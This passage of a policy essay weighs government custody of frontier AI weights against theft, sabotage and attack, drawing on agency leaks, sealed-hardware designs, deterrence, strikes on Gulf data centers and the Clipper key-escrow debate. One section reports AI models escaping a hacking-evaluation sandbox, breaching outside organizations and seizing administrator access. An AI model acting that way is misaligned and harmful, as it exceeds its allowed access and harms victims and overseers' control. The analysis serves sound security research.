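Some of the models in an exchange may not need protection. NSPM-11 lets agencies adapt open-source models and build their own, and there is no point in guarding one copy of a model that anyone can download. For the proprietary frontier models, though, the memorandum mostly encourages wider distribution. Under Section 2(b), agencies should make the AI they customize or develop available across the national security agencies where possible. Section 5(e) requires a strategy and guidance on baseline security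 practices, but these have the same 120-day deadline as the exchanges, and the guidance must then go through a White House review before publication. The exchanges could therefore open before the agencies have final rules for securing their contents.

The formula covers one model at a time, so it leaves out the risk of storing several companies' models together. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 could put several companies' models on the same classified networks. A thief who broke into a network holding all their weights could get every company's models, rather than just one developer's. Unreleased models and research versions would stay with the developers, so in that respect their collections would still be more valuable.

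### The records of agencies and companies

US agencies have lost digital weapons before. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Within about three months of its release in April 2017, other attackers had used it in two of the most destructive cyberattacks to date. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion in damage, by the estimates that Nevo and colleagues cite. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had taken them from an isolated internal network the year before. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The agency's internal review put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the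 upper figure is large enough to hold the weights of a frontier model. The review also acknowledged that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

The developers' record is no better. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May, and in late June staff investigated an alert and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes two break-ins at OpenAI on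 July 19, one of which involved stolen company credentials. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). By late September the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Axios. OpenAI's summary mentions no theft of weights, and no human directed the attacks, but a foreign intelligence service could have used the same gaps. A year earlier, the Gladstone AI report on a national superintelligence project had concluded that neither the AI companies nor their data centers could stop a state from stealing weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

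None of this gives a value for p_L or p_G. The public knows about the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 because the people who had the files wanted attention, and a spy who stole weights would want to avoid it. The agencies have also guarded far more secrets, for far longer, than any AI company has. Still, because Schulte already had inside access, Vault 7 is a reason to doubt any estimate that puts the risk to an isolated government copy near zero.

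The OpenAI incident raises a different worry about extra copies: the model itself might be the thief. The agents in the July tests ran without the instructions, filters and monitoring that OpenAI applies to its public products. When the company later tested the model with the standard ChatGPT setup, its tendency to attack infrastructure could drop by a factor of more than 100. A government that ran its copy without equivalent safeguards would recreate the July conditions on a network full of secrets, and it may want looser safeguards for some of its work. This risk comes from running a copy rather than merely storing it, though an air gap would make it much harder for the model to send anything out.

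### Hardware that keeps the weights sealed

All of these calculations are based on the assumption that whoever controls a machine can read the files on it. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor must decrypt them before using them, and an administrator or intruder can copy them then. If hardware could run a model without ever releasing its weights in readable form, a government could use the model on its own premises without having a copy in the usual sense.

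*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. The mildest is to decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor. A stricter method uses tiny physical differences to identify each chip, so that the model runs correctly only on the chip it belongs to. The most extreme is to build the weights permanently into the silicon. That would leave no ordinary file to steal, but a government would presumably need new chips for every new model.

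Sealed processor areas are the closest to everyday use. The experts in the 2024 RAND study agreed overwhelmingly that this approach, known as confidential computing, was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production at the time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloud companies and chip makers now sell it, and that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for running frontier models. But the paper calls the gap between demonstrations and working systems substantial, and says the technology was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

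Gekker and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and does all the computing inside its own boundary. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Requests would go in and answers would come out through a narrow channel, and the device would erase its contents if someone tried to open the case. The nearest existing products are the hardware modules that banks and others use to guard encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, and this one would need something like a full AI processor. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance that could hold off a state, and think the complete module is "likely several years away" from production. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells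 security testing to AI developers and governments. They disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, mainly those on audits, testing and standards.

A sealed data center may be possible sooner than a sealed chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 facilities that would only run finished models. They would be divided into strictly separated parts, with links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Two years earlier, Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, but RAND now says that facilities of this narrower kind can be built with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access. Those limits might suit an agency that needs one dependable model, but would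 be close to unworkable for a company that changes its models every day.

How much such hardware would help depends on which copy it protects. In the earlier example, the risk of theft was 10% for the developer's copy and 5% for the government's, for a total of 14.5%. If sealed hardware cut a holder's risk to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 10.5% if only the government used it, about 5.5% if only the developer did, and about 1% if both did. Protecting the developer's copy helps more but is harder, because the developer's researchers have to keep training and altering the model. Gekker and colleagues note that most current work on confidential computing covers only running finished models.

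Even a perfect module wouldn't stop distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem, but suggest that the module could limit how much detail each answer reveals and watch for suspicious patterns of questions.

Someone also has to control the keys that unlock the weights and approve software updates. This could be the developer, the government, the chip maker, or several of them, each holding part of the key. If the government alone controls the keys, it may be able to extract the weights, and its module is then an ordinary government copy with stronger security. If the developer controls them, it may be able to stop the model from running, a power that NSPM-11 directs agencies to deny to any company whose AI the armed forces depend on.

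## Does state custody deter attack or invite it?

The risk figures above are based on a fixed level of effort by a rival. But a foreign government decides how hard to try, and its decision may depend on who holds the weights. Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence, an idea usually credited to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack would fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded.

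A government copy does little by itself to make theft harder, since a thief can still go after the developer's copy. Aschenbrenner's merged project would do more, because it would leave no copy outside the guarded site.

Threatening punishment looks more promising. Gekker and colleagues list a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security, partly because frontier models belong to private companies and the US has made no clear commitment about what it would do to a state that stole or sabotaged one. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the risk of attacking is acceptable. If the weights were on government machines, an attack on them would clearly be the government's problem.

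But the government can make that threat without holding the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a largely classified plan for the agencies and a short public warning, backed by measures such as sanctions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Private companies own most of the US power grid, so the government evidently doesn't need to own something to threaten retaliation over it.

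### Stealing from companies and spying on governments

State custody may even weaken the threat of punishment for theft. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The understanding did not cover spying on governments, which both countries do and intended to keep doing. On this reading, moving weights from a company's data center to a government vault would take them out of the category of things China has promised not to steal.

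The US response to another theft that year supports the argument. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, said he would have done the same given the chance, and blamed the US for guarding the files badly. The administration was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking that summer, but according to press reports it excluded the personnel records theft because it considered it traditional intelligence work. The Justice Department has never charged a Chinese official over the theft.

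In the 2017 hack of Equifax, a credit bureau, thieves took personal data on about 145 million Americans, which a spy service could use in much the same way as the personnel files. This time the victim was a company, and in 2020 the Justice Department charged four Chinese military officers. Attorney General William Barr said at the time that the US doesn't normally charge members of foreign militaries or intelligence services, but makes exceptions. The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied AI secrets into a notes app, is a less close comparison. He was an employee living in California, so we can learn little from his case about how Washington treats foreign spies. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026, and each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

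A developer does lose some protection by giving the government a copy of its weights, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. The 2015 US-China understanding depends on what the thief wants the material for, not on who owns it. A Chinese agency that stole Claude from Anthropic to hack foreign ministries would arguably not be breaking it. Giving the government a copy mostly changes what others will presume about the thief's motive. Prosecutors could still bring charges over the theft of a government copy, because it contains the developer's trade secrets. They have brought charges over military technology before. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal data on the C-17 military transport plane from Boeing.

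The protection was never strong either. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of violating the understanding, and the four officers in the Equifax case have never appeared in an American court. State custody probably makes punishment harsher for insiders, since leaking classified material brings heavy sentences, as Joshua Schulte found after taking the CIA's hacking tools. The US would give up some of its standing to protest when a foreign state steals the weights. That standing is worth having but probably wouldn't stop a government that badly wanted a frontier model.

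### When a data center becomes a lawful target

A rival could also try to destroy the machines that run a model. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines the term. The US, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the definition binds them as customary law and that the Pentagon's own manual accepts it. The definition has two conditions, and a target must meet both.

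The target must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. For a data center, the relevant criteria are use (what the armed forces do with it now) and purpose (what they intend to do with it later). These are fairly easy to meet, since processing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would each be enough. A contract between the cloud company and the military would not be enough, because the particular building has to serve the military.

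Destroying, capturing or disabling the target must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The advantage must be concrete, though not necessarily immediate, and the attacker needs enough information to judge it beforehand. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

The answer therefore depends on whether the weights are in use or only stored. A model that helps choose targets or analyze intercepted messages meets both conditions, and so does the data center it runs on. Weights that sit encrypted in a vault contribute nothing to current operations. They might still qualify through their purpose if the armed forces plan to load them when their main machines fail, but destroying a spare gains the attacker little while other copies survive. Just Security argues that hitting one of several sites that store the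 same military data still offers a definite but smaller advantage, which the attacker must weigh against the expected harm to civilians. The case for attacking an idle backup of a commercial model is weaker than the case for attacking live intelligence files. A data center also does not qualify merely because it trained a model that the military later began using.

Whether a site is a lawful target therefore depends much more on what a government does with a model than on whether it has custody. Hosting a model for military operations can make a contractor's building a lawful target even though the government holds no weights. Testing a model for dangerous abilities probably would not make a site a lawful target. Venado, which has a copy of o3, is a special case because it belongs to a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons and would be a high-priority target for an enemy even without any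 AI.

Custody affects who gets hurt in an attack. When military and civilian work share a building, the United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a target and that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military models in shared commercial clouds makes attacks on civilian infrastructure easier to justify. The law of war also requires governments to separate military and civilian work where feasible, and some already do. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon, and quotes a lawyer who says a data center used "solely or primarily" for military work can be targeted. Bombing a government copy on government machines is likewise easier to justify, but it is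 less likely to cut off banks and hospitals, which is one of the better arguments for a government copy over hosted use in a shared cloud.

### The data centers hit in the war with Iran

These legal questions became practical on March 1, 2026, the day after the US and Israel attacked Iran. According to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026), Iranian drones "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The damage interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, and service in the Emirates had not fully recovered eleven days later.

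Iran very probably meant to hit the two data centers in the Emirates. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites the precision of Iran's other strikes and a list of "legitimate targets", including American technology companies, that an Iranian news agency published afterwards. It is less certain that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had targeted the site to find out what role such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That would be a poor legal defense even if it were true, because an attacker has to identify a military objective before attacking it.

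Nobody has shown publicly that the US military used any of the three buildings. The military uses Amazon's cloud, and news organizations reported that it used Claude, which runs on that cloud, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the war. But US rules generally keep military data in the United States or on American bases. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work, and suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors in the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

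Later reports are patchier. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, according to NDTV. The next day Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied it (China Daily, 2026). On April 3 an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the US bombed Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

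Strikes also hit computing sites in Iran. On March 11 a missile hit a Tehran building belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank with historical links to the military. NDTV calls the building a data center, Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls it a digital security center, and Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) calls it an administrative building. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that an airstrike on April 6 damaged a data center at Sharif University of Technology that supported Iran's AI platform. Neither the US nor Israel claimed that strike. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) quotes a student newsletter that said the damaged parts of the campus were used for drone research. A professor there told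 the Associated Press that the university was "a purely academic institution".

Private ownership didn't protect Amazon's buildings, and Iran didn't need proof of state custody, or even of military use, to attack them. This is good evidence that private data centers are targets even without state custody. It is much weaker evidence about frontier weights, because no public account suggests that Iran was after a model, and wrecking a building in Dubai doesn't destroy copies kept elsewhere. Iran also had to choose targets within reach, and its drones don't have the range to hit Virginia or New Mexico. The serious worry for weights inside the US is therefore an attack by China or Russia, which would risk nuclear war.

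### Would a rival sabotage a state's AI project?

A great power might attack anyway if the stakes were high enough, according to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through superintelligence. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

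They argue that rivals would fear a state that alone had superintelligence, because it might invent weapons that defeat their nuclear forces, and no promise of good behavior would reassure them. It might also lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore act before the project succeeded, starting with spying and covert interference in training runs, then cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centers if those failed. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics later that year, say the clearest trigger would be AI that does AI research with no humans involved. They stress that MAIM rests on preemption, not retaliation. A government that expects to lose its project to sabotage has less reason to start one, even if it could never prove who was responsible. In Snyder's terms, this deterrence is closer to denial than to punishment.

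The proposal's weak point is detection, because a rival has to know how far along a project is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal admits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think secret data centers may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites work as one. They would track the chips instead, but that requires cooperation that rivals close to sabotaging each other are unlikely to offer. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race rather than their proposal, which includes inspections and other ways for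 each side to monitor the other.

Critics worry even more about escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr says that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. If leaders did believe it, they would watch each other with near paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which a rival must strike or lose. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise red line, and note that nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the US would bring a nuclear response. Their point about red lines is fair, but it doesn't address the problem of a government that wrongly believes its rival has crossed one.

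This dispute matters for custody because custody is usually meant to improve security, which removes rivals' milder options. A rival that can steal a model or quietly spoil a training run has less need for a missile strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence of this kind would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models.

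Taken literally, this argument would favor leaving weights easy to steal, which is hard to accept. Thieves who aren't worried about superintelligence would take them too, and theft by criminals would not preserve the balance of power. Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that nuclear peace held because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. On this view, the US should disperse, conceal and harden its AI systems until a first strike would be pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

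Keeping extra copies of the weights makes it less likely that an attack destroys them all, but more likely that a thief gets one. If an attack had a 20% chance of destroying each of two copies, independently, the chance of losing both would be only 4%. A government should therefore want more copies if it worries more about bombs than about spies. However, a developer could get most of the benefit by keeping an encrypted backup offline, with no government involved. A backup also wouldn't replace a destroyed data center's computing power, which is the scarce resource.

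### Does visible custody give a rival a stronger motive?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more Washington treats frontier AI as an asset to deny to China, the more Beijing will regard American laboratories as part of a national security project and read each of their ties to the government as evidence of containment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments that expect the US to use powerful AI against them may be tempted into preventive conflict, even at some risk of nuclear war. Gekker and colleagues add that public warnings naming AI systems as strategic assets signal to an enemy that the systems are valuable and perhaps vulnerable.

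One reply to the claim that state custody invites attack is that leading laboratories are targets whoever owns them. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on a rival's technology. Gekker and colleagues say that intelligence assessments consistently find that major adversaries target American AI through hacking, human spies and suppliers. Beijing also has no particular reason to trust in a separation between company and state, since it knows that the Pentagon uses commercial models and that Washington could try to take more control in a crisis.

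This reply is close to decisive for theft. A frontier model is worth stealing for what it can do, which doesn't change when it is stored on a government computer. A thief might learn something from a government copy about what the agency wants the model for, particularly if the agency has fine-tuned it, but the model was already worth stealing before the government had a copy.

The reply is less convincing for sabotage and armed attack, because the rival's motive depends on what it thinks the state is about to do. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a state's red lines on attacks against its AI infrastructure will depend on how integral the AI is to its military. The attacker's fears probably depend on the same thing. The copy of o3 that went to Los Alamos can't have alarmed anyone much, because the model was already on public sale. But a guarded desert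 site where the government had gathered the country's best researchers and most of its advanced chips would look like a bid for dominance, and it would put most of what a saboteur needed to destroy in one place.

Keeping custody secret wouldn't solve this. Guards and threats can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them, and a hidden project would look worse than an announced one if the rival's spies later discovered it. The government could instead announce what it holds and what it uses the models for, and let a rival verify some of that. This would be fairly easy for a copy of a commercial model, but very hard for the kind of project most likely to frighten a rival into attacking.

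## What does the fight over encryption keys teach about government copies?

In 1993 the US government proposed keeping copies of the keys to encrypted phone calls, and officials and cryptographers have argued about such schemes ever since. Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a long secret number, and anyone with the right key can unscramble it. Under key escrow, a third party stores copies of the keys so that the state can obtain them when the law allows. Much of what people now say about government copies of model weights first came up in that argument, including the worry that foreigners won't buy the product.

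### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted the call. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it. US law then classed encryption as a munition, so a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad had little chance of getting an export license. Products with the Clipper chip would get one fairly easily.

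*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes how the key escrow system worked. Both are sympathetic sources, since Smid managed the program at NIST and Denning had reviewed it for the government.

1. In a secure facility, a computer generated a secret key for each chip and split it into two shares. The first share was a random number. The second was whatever number would give the chip's key when combined with the first. Neither share revealed anything about the key by itself.
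2. NIST stored one share and the Treasury Department stored the other. Both kept them encrypted on floppy disks, in safes that took two people to open.
3. When two people made an encrypted call, their phones agreed on a fresh key for that call. Each chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with its own secret key.
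4. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap read the serial number from this block and sent it to both agencies. Officers from each agency carried their share to a special decryption machine, which joined the two shares, recovered the call's key and unscrambled the conversation.
5. By the end of the authorized period, the investigators had to erase the chip's key and confirm to both agencies that they had done so.

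The designers worried about loss as well as theft, so each agency kept four copies of every share, two at its main site and two at a backup site. They worried less about misuse by the government itself. NIST and the Treasury both belong to the executive branch, so splitting the key between them would protect against a burglar or a corrupt officer at one agency, but much less against an administration that ordered both to cooperate.

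### The flaw that Blaze found

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid access field from the other phone. This was supposed to stop people from using the NSA's strong encryption while withholding the field, which investigators needed. But the receiving chip didn't have the other chip's secret key, so it couldn't check whether the field contained the key to the call. Blaze (1994) showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the chip could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed partly from the rest of the data.

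The check was only 16 bits long, so a block of random data had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random blocks on their own device until one passed, then send that one. The receiving device would accept it, but a wiretapper who opened the field would find gibberish. The search took about 42 minutes on the prototype computer card that Blaze tested.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw didn't expose anyone's messages and that the search, which it said took 28 minutes based on an earlier draft of the paper, was too slow for phone calls. Denning and Smid added that finished cards could lock up after too many bad attempts. These were fair replies. NIST also said that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would more likely use a different device, which is true but weakens the case for a scheme meant to catch criminals.

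### Why the scheme failed

Only AT&T ever made a commercial Clipper product, a phone that cost more than $1,000, and hardly anyone bought it. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's caption to a photograph of the phone's circuit board, the government became the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

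In a March 1994 poll of 1,000 Americans for Time (1994) and CNN, 80% opposed the chip once they heard what it was. Critics were already saying that foreign customers wouldn't buy equipment if the US held the keys. Jarvis and Martin argue in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that this commercial fear finally ended key escrow, because the technology industry convinced the government that escrow would hold back the industry's growth abroad. They relied partly on interviews with about a dozen participants, some of whom, they acknowledge, had reputations to defend. Key escrow also faced other pressures, as free encryption software was spreading around the world and several people had gone to court over the export rules.

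Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required special hardware, and the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. NIST did not withdraw the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until 2015.

### The cryptographers' case and the case for lawful access

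*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) makes the classic technical case against escrow. Its objections apply to all such systems, however well designed. Escrow creates a second route to the message that the user doesn't control and insiders can abuse. A store of many people's keys is also worth far more to a thief than any one person's key. Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of destroying each key after use so that someone who later steals keys can't read old messages.

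The 1997 report also stressed that a system covering the whole internet would need a great many key holders, who would have to check requests from a great many police forces and answer them quickly without being fooled. The preface to the 1998 edition called the report's main finding "substantively unchallenged".

All 11 of the original authors and four new ones returned to the subject when police began asking for access to encrypted phones and messages. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that the danger had grown because far more of life now depended on these systems. Access features would make software more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws. They also asked what would happen when other countries demanded the same access, and wanted officials to produce a concrete technical proposal that experts could examine.

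Supporters of lawful access start from the principle, which most people accept in other settings, that a judge can authorize the police to search a house or open a parcel. A British government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said the online world should be no different, and that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". Aschenbrenner objects to leaving superintelligence in the hands of a chief executive for much the same reason.

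Supporters of government access also have technical replies. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed in 2018 that phone makers guard unlocking keys the way they already guard the keys that approve software updates, whose theft would also be a disaster. Critics answered that companies use update keys fairly rarely, whereas police would want phones unlocked all the time, and each use is a chance for something to go wrong. Two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested the same year that messaging companies could silently add an investigator to a chat. This would leave the encryption unchanged, but the app would have to mislead its users about who was in the chat.

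Blaze found that investigators met encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official US report for 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Phone makers have since begun encrypting devices by default, so the figure is a poor guide to how badly investigators need a way around encryption today.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine tried to get past the stalemate in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). The committee accepted that any access mechanism weakens security to some degree, and that having none hampers investigations to some degree. It made no recommendation for or against access, but set out eight questions to ask of any specific proposal. They cover whether the proposal would work at the speed and scale investigators want; how it would affect security, civil liberties and commerce; who would pay; how it fits with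 existing law; how other countries would respond; and who would oversee it. Judging each proposal separately is a good way to approach weights too, because the answers for a login for testers would be very different from those for a copy on an agency's own machines.

### When intruders use the state's access

The cryptographers' warnings about misuse came true in Greece, where intruders spied on the government through a wiretapping function meant for the authorities. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson switches, and an upgrade had given them software that could copy calls for the police. Vodafone hadn't bought the companion program that would have managed the wiretaps and kept records of them.

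Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, someone planted hidden software in the switches. It turned on the copying function and sent the copied calls to prepaid mobile phones. The intruders listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister and several of his ministers. The tapping ended in March 2005, after Ericsson investigated undelivered text messages and found the software.

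The second case was much larger. A 1994 US law requires phone carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into several carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine victims. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the hackers had stolen call records, spied on the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The surveillance information might show Beijing which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had complained about for years.

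Neither case involved stolen escrow keys. The Greek case is the clearer evidence because the intruders spied through the wiretap function itself. Salt Typhoon seems to have entered mainly through poorly secured network equipment, and it isn't clear from public accounts how much of its eavesdropping went through the wiretap systems. Both cases also involved live connections. The closest equivalent for a frontier model would be a permanent link that lets an agency log in or receive updates, especially one that nobody watches closely. Such a link is much more exposed than an encrypted file in a vault.

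### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain has revived the dispute. By early 2025 the UK government had reportedly given Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's data only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even if a court orders it to. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from British users.

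Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about the UK's order to Apple, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China. The FBI had gone to court in 2016 to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, so the US objections probably had more to do with which government was asking than with government access itself. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the UK reportedly withdrew one notice and later issued another, which was believed to apply only to the UK.

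In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain British national security cases, refused to keep the whole dispute secret. On November 19, 2026, it confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and found that the government hadn't shown that admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple and campaign groups, including Privacy International, are challenging it, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New users in the UK still can't turn the setting on, though it remains available elsewhere. Existing UK users will have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline at the time of the November ruling.

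Apple could respond by removing one feature from one foreign market. An American AI developer can't respond to its own government that way, since its offices, staff and data centers are mostly in the United States. For almost two years, the British government also wouldn't confirm that an order existed. A developer's customers might have just as much trouble finding out whether a government had obtained a copy of a model.

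### How far the comparison holds

The privacy argument that did so much to turn the public against Clipper mostly doesn't apply to weights, because developers store users' conversations separately and a thief who steals a model doesn't get them. With Clipper, someone who stole the government's escrowed keys could have listened to the calls of everyone who had bought a phone with the chip.

Scale is also a much smaller problem for model weights. The 1997 report dealt with a system that would hold huge numbers of keys and receive constant requests from the police. Frontier weights come from a handful of developers, who release new models every few months, so a government could handle each deposit slowly and with elaborate procedures.

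In other ways, weights are harder to escrow than keys. A developer can't revoke stolen weights, whereas the owner of a stolen key can switch to a new one to protect future messages. Clipper's key holders could also release the key to a single chip for a single investigation without exposing everyone else's calls. Weights can't be released in such a limited way, because anyone who receives a working copy has the whole model.

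The biggest difference is that a government wants keys to read other people's messages, but wants weights to use the model. With Clipper, a leak would have mostly harmed phone users, while investigators got the benefit of the keys, so the key holders had less incentive to be careful. A government that relies on a model and fears that China will get it has strong reasons of its own to guard the weights. But it also wants to use them every day, whereas an investigator needs a key only occasionally.

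### Splitting the key to an encrypted copy

Clipper's method of splitting keys works for weights too. The developer could encrypt a copy of the model and give the enormous encrypted file to the government for storage. The developer could then split the key, which is short enough to print on a card, between several holders.

The simplest version has two shares and needs both, as Clipper did. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. For a scheme in which any two of three holders can recover the key, picture a graph, and let the key be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The developer picks a line with a random slope through that point, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so one holder alone learns nothing. (Real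 systems use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after a certain size, but the idea is the same.)

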